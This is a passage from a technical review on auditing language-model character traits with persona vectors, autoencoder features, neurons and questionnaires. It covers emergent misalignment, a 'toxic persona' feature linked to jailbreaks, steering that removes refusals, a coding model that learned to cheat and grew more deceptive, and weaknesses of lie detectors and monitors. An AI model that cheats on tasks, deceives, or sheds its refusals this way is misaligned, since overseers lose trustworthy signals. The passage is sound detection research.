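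The risk-seeking replies sounded less conscientious, yet steering along the vector raised self-reported conscientiousness. It also raised scores on the other four Big Five traits, with the largest increase in openness. A habit of agreeing with items would produce the same pattern, because the BFI has more forward than reversed items for every trait, and the imbalance is largest for openness.

Kocielnik and colleagues also built directions for agreement by contrasting questionnaire items answered at the top of the scale with the same items answered at the bottom. One used DOSPERT, a questionnaire about how likely someone is to do 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping. This direction was almost perpendicular to one built from descriptions of people who take those kinds of risk, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.036. Two directions built from different descriptions of risk-takers had similarities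 of 0.58 to 0.77 with each other. These models therefore represent endorsing a questionnaire's statements quite differently from being the sort of person the statements describe.

The matching direction for the BFI shifted a risk score computed from BFI answers more than any of the directions meant to capture risk-taking. A direction can evidently have a large effect on a questionnaire score without representing the trait. A regression-fitted direction could in principle resemble either kind. Frising and Balcells recorded activations while the model answered everyday questions rather than while it rated statements, so their directions are probably closer to those derived from descriptions.

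Two of the nine methods involved no acting. In one game, the player decides how many cards to turn over, earning points for each but risking a large loss. Kocielnik and colleagues contrasted rounds in which the model would turn over many cards with rounds in which it would turn over few, and did the same for a game about inflating balloons. Steering along these directions changed the models' choices in all 16 tests. Directions from the five description-based methods, including the persona vector, passed none of their 40 tests. This supports the acting objection, at least for steering.

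But the directions built from choices had only 7% of their usual effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tried them in the other game. The model presumably turns over more cards when the odds are good, so the direction may represent good odds rather than a taste for risk.

### Broad traits and safety traits

For a broad trait such as extraversion, graded scores from many characters have an advantage over a prompt for an extremely outgoing persona, which will draw out only a few of the many ways to be extraverted. Several hundred characters show more of them, and regression can be used to look for what the characters have in common. Frising and Balcells worry, however, that an average over so many characters may not correspond to anything the model represents as a personality. An auditor who uses this method should therefore leave some characters out of the fit and check the readings on those,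 preferably against human ratings.

A standard inventory has almost no items from which to fit a direction for malice or sycophancy. In the 50-item IPIP, the items closest to malice are "I insult people" and "I feel little concern for others", but a tactless, self-absorbed person could agree with both without wishing anyone harm. None of the items is about flattery. Persona prompts need only a description of the trait and some suitable questions, so Zeng and colleagues could cover 53 traits, with 40 questions for each. Persona prompts are the practical choice for safety traits, even though the acting objection is strongest for those traits.

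Refusals are another difficulty. Geng and colleagues found that naming only a negative trait in the prompt suppressed the model's answers. The model answered more readily when the prompt also named a character known for the trait, such as the *Game of Thrones* schemer Petyr Baelish for cunning.

An auditor can combine parts of both methods, because the replies used to fit a direction can be chosen separately from the scores. To measure sycophancy, the developer could prompt its assistant for several degrees of flattery, have people rate the replies on Rehani and colleagues' sycophancy scale, and fit a direction to the ratings. This would give a graded readout without self-report. The assistant would still be acting, so the developer should then test the readout on its fine-tuned versions with no instruction to flatter, and trust it only if it also tracks raters' scores for those replies.

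## Do sparse autoencoder features make better trait readouts?

Every direction described so far starts from a trait that someone has already named, so an auditor who doesn't think of sycophancy won't build a vector for it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that learns a large set of directions from a model's activations without any traits being specified in advance. Researchers then work out what each direction represents.

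### Training an autoencoder and labeling its features

Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few parts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an encoder, which breaks the activation $a$ into parts, and a decoder, which puts it back together:

$$z = \sigma(aW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

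The list $z$ has one number for each feature and is much longer than $a$. In the autoencoders they used, $\sigma$ replaces every number below a learned threshold with zero, which leaves only a few features active. The decoder multiplies each active feature's number by that feature's direction, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

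$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each.

The reply in the earlier example has activations (2, 1, 5). If two of the features have directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), two units of the first and five of the second add up to (1.2, 1.6, 5), which leaves a squared error of 1. One unit of a third feature, along (0.8, −0.6, 0), would remove the error, but adding it lowers the total only if $\lambda$ is less than 1. The autoencoder may therefore leave out a faint pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen also expect training to favor common topics over rare ones, and they warn that the features may not cover everything the model represents.

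Reading a feature takes almost the same arithmetic as reading a persona vector. You take the dot product of the activation with the feature's column of $W_{\text{enc}}$, add a constant, and apply the threshold. Steering uses the decoder's direction instead. Having separate directions may help, since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for reading and steering differ. But the reading direction is trained to help reconstruct activations, so it may not be good at detecting a trait.

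Features are numbered but unlabeled after training. The usual way to label one is to collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they share. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A sensible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

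### Detecting a concept that already has a name

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder features with directions built for named concepts. It used 500 labels from a public list of features for Google's open Gemma 2 models. For each label, a language model wrote replies containing the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished these from replies without the concept, some of which used a related word in another sense. Its score is the ranking measure that Sadeghi and Becker used, on which guessing gets 50%. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

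| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.2% | 0.24 |
| Feature with the matching label | 69.5% | 0.17 |
| Feature chosen using labeled examples | 91.7% | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 91.4% | not tested |
| Prompting a language model | 92.9% | 0.89 |

The feature whose label matched a concept was a poor detector of it, even though every concept came from a feature label, which should have favored the autoencoders. When Wu and colleagues instead chose whichever feature best separated 144 labeled examples, most of the gap closed. This suggests that many labels were wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

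But choosing a feature this way removes much of the reason to use one. An auditor with 144 labeled examples can instead take their difference of means, which detected the concepts slightly better and needs no autoencoder. Writing that many examples costs less than a cent at the prices Wu and colleagues give.

In *AxBench*, a method that only counts words did about as well as the best-chosen features, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts tested. The scores are therefore little help in judging which method would better detect a character trait such as malice when it doesn't show in the wording.

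More recent comparisons have mostly looked at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found that features with their new labels steered a Gemma 2 model nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This supports the idea that poor labels had limited the features' performance. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on concepts with many possible values, such as animals and countries, and none consistently steered better than prompting. Neither study repeated the detection test. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a task closer to a character audit, detecting versions of a model that fine-tuning has made dangerous. Seven named trait directions outperformed autoencoder features on this task.

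### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Features are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what has changed. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder to find out what such training had changed inside the model.

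They fine-tuned some versions of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight fields, and others on correct code or advice. A grader model then scored each version's replies to 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Replies counted as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

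Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder, which had 2.1 million features, on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activation on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, averaged over nine misaligned versions of the model. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less.

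Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten, which ranked tenth by increase in activation, the "toxic persona" feature. In general text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering toward it made GPT-4o sound like a cartoon villain, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

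The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions from the aligned ones, even when Wang and colleagues measured it on a single prompt. It succeeded partly because they had chosen the feature using a ranking based on nine misaligned versions. The low readings for versions trained on good advice are better evidence, because those versions did not affect the ranking. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehavior, a grader could easily spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the original model's autoencoder should still fit.

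The feature also rose in models that passed the behavioral test. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the misalignment score was still 0%, but the feature was substantially more active. Misaligned replies appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, so the rise at 5% was an early warning of what more of the same data would do. It is less clear that the 5% models themselves were dangerous. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks is a stronger example, because it also scored 0% on the 44 prompts while the feature rose, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

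### Finding a trait nobody thought to test

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature with prompts already known to draw out the bad behavior. An auditor looking for an unknown trait has no such prompts, so the researchers also ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. However, an auditor who steers with a feature to show that it causes a behavior must know which behavior to look for.

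An auditor also has to recognize the important features in a long list. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. For each, they compared a version trained on subtly harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject. Most of the 200 features that rose most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many tracked things like conversation layout or particular tokens. The rest included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

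Vetter and colleagues used the labels to pick about 30 candidates per model from features that had risen or fallen. A fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when steered. How far a feature had risen did not predict its effect, so an auditor cannot just pick the feature that rose most. The labels were more useful. In three of the models, the selected features produced misaligned replies at average rates of 2.2–4.6% at their best settings, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same lists.

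Three of the four Llama features that worked also appear in Arditi and Chen's *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), which selected features differently. But Vetter and colleagues used the autoencoder from that project, so both methods chose from the same set of features. The overlap might not have appeared if each team had trained its own autoencoder.

Training can also weaken good traits, which a developer would miss by looking only for new bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice relate to helpful-assistant personas and help cause aligned behavior. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that features for refusal, empathy and assistant identity became less active.

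### One trait, several features

An autoencoder may have no single feature for the trait an auditor cares about. Wang and colleagues found one feature for long passages of sarcastic advice, another for sarcasm in reported speech and a third for sarcastic fictional characters. The three directions were more similar to each other than random directions are, but they were not interchangeable. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes it as typical for one concept to be spread across many features. Sycophancy could similarly split into features for praise, agreement and apology. An auditor who read only the praise feature would then miss an assistant that had started giving in to every objection.

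Splitting a trait across several features can also show differences that a single "evil" vector would blur. Steering with the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while those trained on subtly bad advice tended to activate an understatement feature.

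Which features exist depends on the autoencoder's training data. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that training on a collection of chats gave the most effective features for chat applications. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This is a reliability problem, because a developer that retrains its autoencoder may not be able to compare new readings with old ones.

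The developer can avoid some of these problems by using features only to search for traits. It could compare its assistant before and after fine-tuning, read the labels of the features that changed most, and steer with the plausible ones. If this search turned up flattery, the developer could build a persona vector for it.

### Reading single neurons

The model's own neurons, thousands in each layer, need no extra training. For every token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the activation. Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

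*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, of Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in the open model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be extensions of one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

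*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supports part of this argument by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automatic label, which is based on when it is active, does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

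Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a trait may involve many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. Larger models also use more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was still about twenty times as many neurons in total.

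In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much as autoencoder features had in *AxBench*. Neurons were more useful for searching, since comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden.

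## What else might a trait direction pick up?

A sycophancy reading can rise because the assistant flatters users more, but also because it has become chattier, talks about different subjects or refuses less often. These other changes can raise the reading whether the direction comes from persona prompts, questionnaire scores or an autoencoder. The choice of where in the model to take the reading can also make a readout look better than it is.

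### The layer and the token

The best layer for reading a direction varies much more from model to model than the best layer for steering with it, so an auditor who reads a direction where it steered best may not be using the best layer for reading. In the three models of *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, the best layer for reading emotions ranged from 29% of the way through the model to the very end, while the best layer for steering toward one ranged from 48% to 74%. A poor choice of layer may make little difference, though. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 44% of the depth. Averaged over the concepts they tested, that layer's ranking score was within 0.4 percentage points of the best layer's in every model.

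Trying every layer and keeping the best inflates the apparent accuracy. Suppose a readout is right 80% of the time at each of 32 layers, and the auditor tests it on 100 replies. Chance typically moves each layer's result by about 4 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 88% on average. Trying three token positions at each layer would raise the number of candidates from 32 to 96.

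The actual inflation is usually smaller, because neighboring layers have similar activations. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate data and found a difference of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found much larger differences for models of brain recordings, with an average of 3.4 points and a maximum of 19.1. Small test sets make the problem worse. *PRISM* (2026) chose layers for detecting unsafe actions by tool-using models, but for one model it had only two unsafe replies to choose with. The score averaged the accuracy on unsafe replies with the accuracy on other replies, so each of those two replies accounted for 25 points.

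*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the reading layer on the training data alone, and it chooses the steering layers separately. This works only if the training data resemble the data the readout is later used on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard selection procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors, which then did little better than chance on most other tests.

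An auditor should be suspicious of a readout that works best in such early layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) looked for signs of social bias in two small, older models and found that the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. The paper's explanation is that the evidence lay in particular words, which are easiest to detect in early layers. A sycophancy readout that works best there may just be detecting words like "brilliant".

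### Style and topic

A model playing a villain may write shorter, more theatrical replies than it otherwise would, and one playing a flatterer may use more exclamation marks. A direction built from such replies will partly measure these differences in style, and may track the character's way of talking more than its actions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how much a persona representation overlaps with style and topic in Qwen 2.5 14B. The persona contrast was between a writer who gives reckless, harmful guidance and one who gives careful, helpful guidance. For each question, the model wrote one reply under a neutral prompt. It then read that reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the reckless writer and once after a prompt describing the careful one. Because the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations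 reflects the description of the writer rather than the wording of the reply.

Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sports and code. The same procedure with prompts about style (formal or casual, terse or florid, and so on) and about subject matter gave sets of differences for comparison. For each kind of contrast, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each field, then combined the fields into a shared "core" of eight directions. The overlap between two cores is

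$$X = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the cores once their directions have been paired as closely as possible. The result is 1 if the cores coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two single directions, it would simply be the square of their cosine similarity.

The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. The model's activations have 5,120 numbers, so two random sets of eight directions would overlap by only about 0.0016 (8/5,120), and chance does not explain the overlaps. They are still fairly small, since about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. Nadaf had decided beforehand to treat persona as distinct only if the overlap was below 0.30.

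Style can seriously distort a readout even when the average overlap is small. The eight squared cosines for style add up to about 1.5, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable, so one or two directions in the persona core lie close to style and the rest have little to do with it. A persona vector is a single direction and could be of either kind. Even an overlap of 0.182 corresponds to a cosine of 0.43 with the nearest style direction. If a change of tone moves the activations 10 units along that style direction, the trait reading changes by 4.3 units with no change in the trait.

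These figures come from one model and one contrast, and Nadaf notes that other style prompts could give different results. For an ordinary persona vector the overlap is probably larger, because the two groups of replies also differ in wording. But there is good evidence that the persona directions represent more than style. Adding them to the activations of the untouched model raised the share of misaligned replies from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

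The persona directions also had an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction of the default assistant. This supports the suspicion that an "evil" vector partly measures how far the model has moved from its usual character. Nadaf tested whether this overlap explained the effect on behavior. Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0%, and it did so even after Nadaf had subtracted the part shared with the assistant direction. (It also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data.)

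An auditor can subtract style from a trait direction in the same way. If $u$ is a style direction of length 1, the corrected direction is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

and a change along $u$ no longer affects the reading. But a gushing tone is part of what people mean by sycophancy, so a correction that removes all of it may make the readout worse.

### Other traits and refusal

A trait direction can also pick up other traits, and these can be harder to separate out than style. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built directions for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and eagerness to use tools. Steering with them mostly changed one shared tendency, to act instead of asking the user. A high reading on one of these directions would therefore be weak evidence for its particular trait.

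Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked at a compliant persona, one that does what the user asks without objections. They built its direction from contrastive persona prompts in a Llama model and a Qwen model. They built a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on 450 harmless requests from the average on 450 harmful ones. (These requests differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the refusal direction may itself contain some topic.)

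The cosine similarity between the compliance and refusal directions was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. Zhong and Li call this approximately perpendicular, and both values are far from the −1 of exact opposites. But they are larger in magnitude than the cosines with a random direction, which were all below 0.045, and than the typical random cosine in spaces this large, which is about 0.016. A compliance readout will therefore fall somewhat when activations move toward refusal.

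Steering showed a much stronger connection between persona and refusal than the cosines suggest. Llama normally refused 97.4% of 313 harmful requests, and steering toward the compliant persona reduced this to 1.6%. Most of the lost refusals became incoherent text, while 42% of all replies were real compliance. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction from Llama's activations at layer 20 alone, which brought refusals back to 96.8%. But they had added the direction at that same layer, so the removal mostly undid the steering. Removing it two layers later instead is a better test, and this restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction there had no effect. An auditor who saw only the cosine of −0.180 could easily have concluded that persona and refusal were barely related.

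Refusals can also distort the data used to build a direction. Suppose the "evil" prompt makes the model refuse some questions. If those refusals stay in the group meant to show the trait, the direction will point partly toward refusal, and a model that becomes more cautious will score as more evil. This is a good reason to filter the replies with a judge model, but filtering can introduce its own bias. Suppose half the questions are about dangerous subjects and the model plays the villain only for the harmless half. After filtering, the evil group has only harmless subjects, while the other group has both. The direction now points away from dangerous subjects, so a reply about explosives will score as less evil than it should. Keeping or dropping both replies to a question together, as Sun and Zhang did, prevents this imbalance, but the direction is still built only from questions the model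 was willing to answer as a villain.

The same selection can affect which traits researchers study. Lu and colleagues also tried to build vectors for 240 traits, and kept each one only when enough of its paired prompts produced judge scores at least 50 points apart. A trait that the model does not act out is excluded, as "evil" was when Zeng and colleagues tried to extract it from gpt-oss-20b. To see whether refusals have affected a direction, an auditor can count them in both groups and check whether ordinary refusals, on harmless as well as harmful subjects, produce unusual readings on it.

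### Traits that do not follow a straight line

Measuring a trait by projection assumes that the trait grows along a straight line. Suppose it instead follows a circle of radius 10, with an absent trait at 0°, a strong one at 90° and an extreme one at 180°. Projecting onto the vector from absent to strong gives −7.1 for the absent trait and 7.1 for the strong one, which is the right order. But the reading peaks at 10 halfway between strong and extreme, then falls back to 7.1 for the extreme trait, the same as for the strong one.

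Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, found evidence of curvature in three models with 7–8 billion weights. They had each model play about 2,000 personas, 500 of them literary characters, and answer 40 questions as each one. A persona's position was its average activation minus the activation with no persona. Xu and colleagues then measured the distance between personas in a straight line and along a path through neighboring personas.

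To test which distance better reflected behavior, each persona was compared with one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. The similar persona was closer in 61–62% of comparisons by straight-line distance and in 66–68% by distance along the path. Using the path distance raised accuracy by 11–12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs with the most curved paths, but by little more than 1 point for the quarter with the straightest.

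Only part of this gain comes from curvature. Just over 2 of the 5–6 points came from scaling each direction by how much personas vary along it, while still measuring distance in a straight line. This scaling is similar to the variance correction that the standard persona-vector recipe lacks. Even the better distance measure was wrong on about a third of the comparisons, which Xu and colleagues had chosen to be clear-cut.

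They mapped whole personas, so their results don't show that sycophancy by itself follows a curve. Frising and Balcells suggest that a trait might vary nonlinearly or occupy several directions at once. The developer can test its own readout on replies that people have rated at several levels of flattery, including extreme ones. If the readings level off or fall while the ratings keep rising, a single direction is a poor measure over that range.

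### From chat to agents

Researchers usually build trait directions from short chats, but developers also deploy the same models as agents that use tools over many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether directions that induce or prevent refusal work the same way in both settings. The agent setting had simulated tools and a longer prompt with instructions on format and tool use.

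Pinto's earlier analysis, *Present but Rescaled*, divided the effect of steering in the agent setting by its effect in chat and treated the ratio as a property of the model. The later tests showed that this ratio depends on the strength of the steering. In Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, so the same direction could appear to have much less effect in the agent setting than in chat, or slightly more. In each of the five cases that Pinto could score this way, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others.

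Pinto therefore compared the steering strength needed to produce half the full effect. In the agent setting, Gemma 3 12B needed 38% less strength than in chat, while Llama needed about 21% more. The Llama result is less certain because the difference is no longer clearly distinct from zero under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. No single conversion factor between the two settings seems to work for every model.

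A readout involves no steering, but the change of setting affects it too. Before Pinto applied any steering, Llama's activation at the end of the prompt had a cosine of −0.328 with the steering direction in chat and −0.175 in the agent setting. The activations were also about 11% shorter in the agent setting. Together these changes would move the raw projection roughly halfway to zero before the model wrote anything. An auditor who set an alarm threshold using chat readings might see the alarm go off whenever the assistant started using tools. The baseline needs to come from the same setting as the reading, so a developer comparing its assistant before and after fine-tuning should use the same kind of task for both readings.

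A trait direction extracted from an assistant may also be unreliable after the model has been heavily retrained. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases that controlled an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length.

### Checks for a trait direction

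A comparison with random directions is easy to pass, because they are nearly perpendicular to almost everything a model represents. For example, Nadaf calculated how the first step of training on insecure code would change a model's weights and compared this with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. The cosine was 0.0192, thousands of times larger than for a random direction, so insecure code seemed to have a very specific effect. But the first step of training on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233. Comparing insecure code with another real direction, rather than a random one, showed that most of the apparent effect had nothing to do with bad intent.

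A developer with a new sycophancy direction could run these checks before relying on it:

- Held-out topics: build the direction from questions on some subjects, such as health and travel, and test it on others, such as code and money. Splitting the replies at random isn't enough, because every subject would then appear on both sides.
- Style-matched pairs: rewrite flattering and candid replies to have the same tone and length, and have people confirm that they still differ in flattery. The readings should differ too. Then rewrite one reply in several styles without changing how much it flatters, and see how far the reading moves.
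- Random directions: test many of them, along with vectors built after shuffling the labels of the replies, a control that Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used. Give the shuffled vectors the same search over layers and token positions as the real one, so that they benefit equally from luck.
- Directions for unrelated concepts: use the same recipe to build directions for things like formality, optimism and refusal. If one of them separates flattering from candid replies about as well as the sycophancy direction does, the readout is not specific to sycophancy.

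## Which score better matches how the model behaves?

A sycophancy readout can pass all of these checks and still predict poorly how the assistant treats its users. To test a trait score directly, researchers compare it with rated behavior or with the choices a model makes. Self-report scores have mostly done badly in these comparisons, while readouts have done better but on easier tests.

### Self-reports across 25 models

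Earlier studies had found that models' questionnaire answers did not predict their behavior, but those questionnaires were written for people, and the Big Five may not describe how language models differ. Contreras wrote his 300 items to rule out this explanation. They cover behavior such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and he grouped them by the pattern of the models' answers. A hundred of the items formed five scales: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help).

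Three judge models then rated all 2,500 replies from the 25 models on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Each correlation below is across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
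| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18, so even a moderate average correlation is unlikely. People and judge models agreed with each other much better, which means the models they rated differed in ways that observers could see.

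Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship. If a questionnaire has reliability $r_{xx}$ and the ratings have reliability $r_{yy}$, the highest correlation to expect between them is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of .62, which limits their correlation with the questionnaire scores to about .78. The correlation was −.14. People rated guardedness more consistently than any other quality, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

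Verbosity is a partial exception. Its human ratings had a reliability of only .31, so the limit was about .56, and the self-reports reached 71% of it. However, the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity was also almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote (.12), and somewhat more related to how often the model offered further help unasked (.35).

The questionnaire format may be part of the problem. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with items that described a situation and asked the model to choose a response. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Models may answer surveys in a particular way that doesn't carry over to anything else.

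### Tasks and scenarios

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks from psychology. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to respond to a moral dilemma, presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Only about 24% of the associations between trait scores and task results were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that human studies predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

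Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, which greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. But *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found a link between the two in most of its models, so the link may depend on the task and the persona.

When traits are broad and tasks are artificial, the questionnaire and the task may measure different things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this mismatch in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by deriving both from the same statements. They reworded questionnaire items as claims about the advice a model gives, then wrote scenarios in which a user must choose between an action that fits the claim and one that goes against it. In one scenario, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings.

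All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people were divided. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, used 3,200 scenarios and found the opposite, that models often reported more emotion-driven impulsiveness than they showed. Across 20 patterns of behavior, the models' self-reports and choices differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

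Both results can be right. The share of impulsive choices depends on how tempting the scenarios are, so there is no reason to expect a model that scores at the midpoint of a questionnaire to choose impulsively in half of them. Comparing how the two measures rank the models avoids this problem, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that even then, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked by behavior.

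A model's behavior also varies with the setting. When Liu and colleagues randomly split each model's scenarios in half, the profiles from the two halves correlated at .93 on average. But a model's profile when it made choices for itself correlated at only .63 on average with its profile when it carried out tasks. A sycophancy score could therefore match how an assistant gives advice but not how it reviews code.

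### When self-reports do predict behavior

Questionnaires on broad traits predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about the exact task they were about to do. For a card game, one item was about intending to turn over cards carefully. The approach comes from the theory of planned behavior, which predicts what people do from their intentions and attitudes toward that specific action. They tested 11 models, each under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions, and correlated self-report with behavior within each model.

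When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior averaged .40 over three tasks, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and their behavior. It was .67 for honesty, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking in the card game. Honesty was measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and held up on review. The highest correlations for Big Five traits on the same tasks were only .06 to .07.

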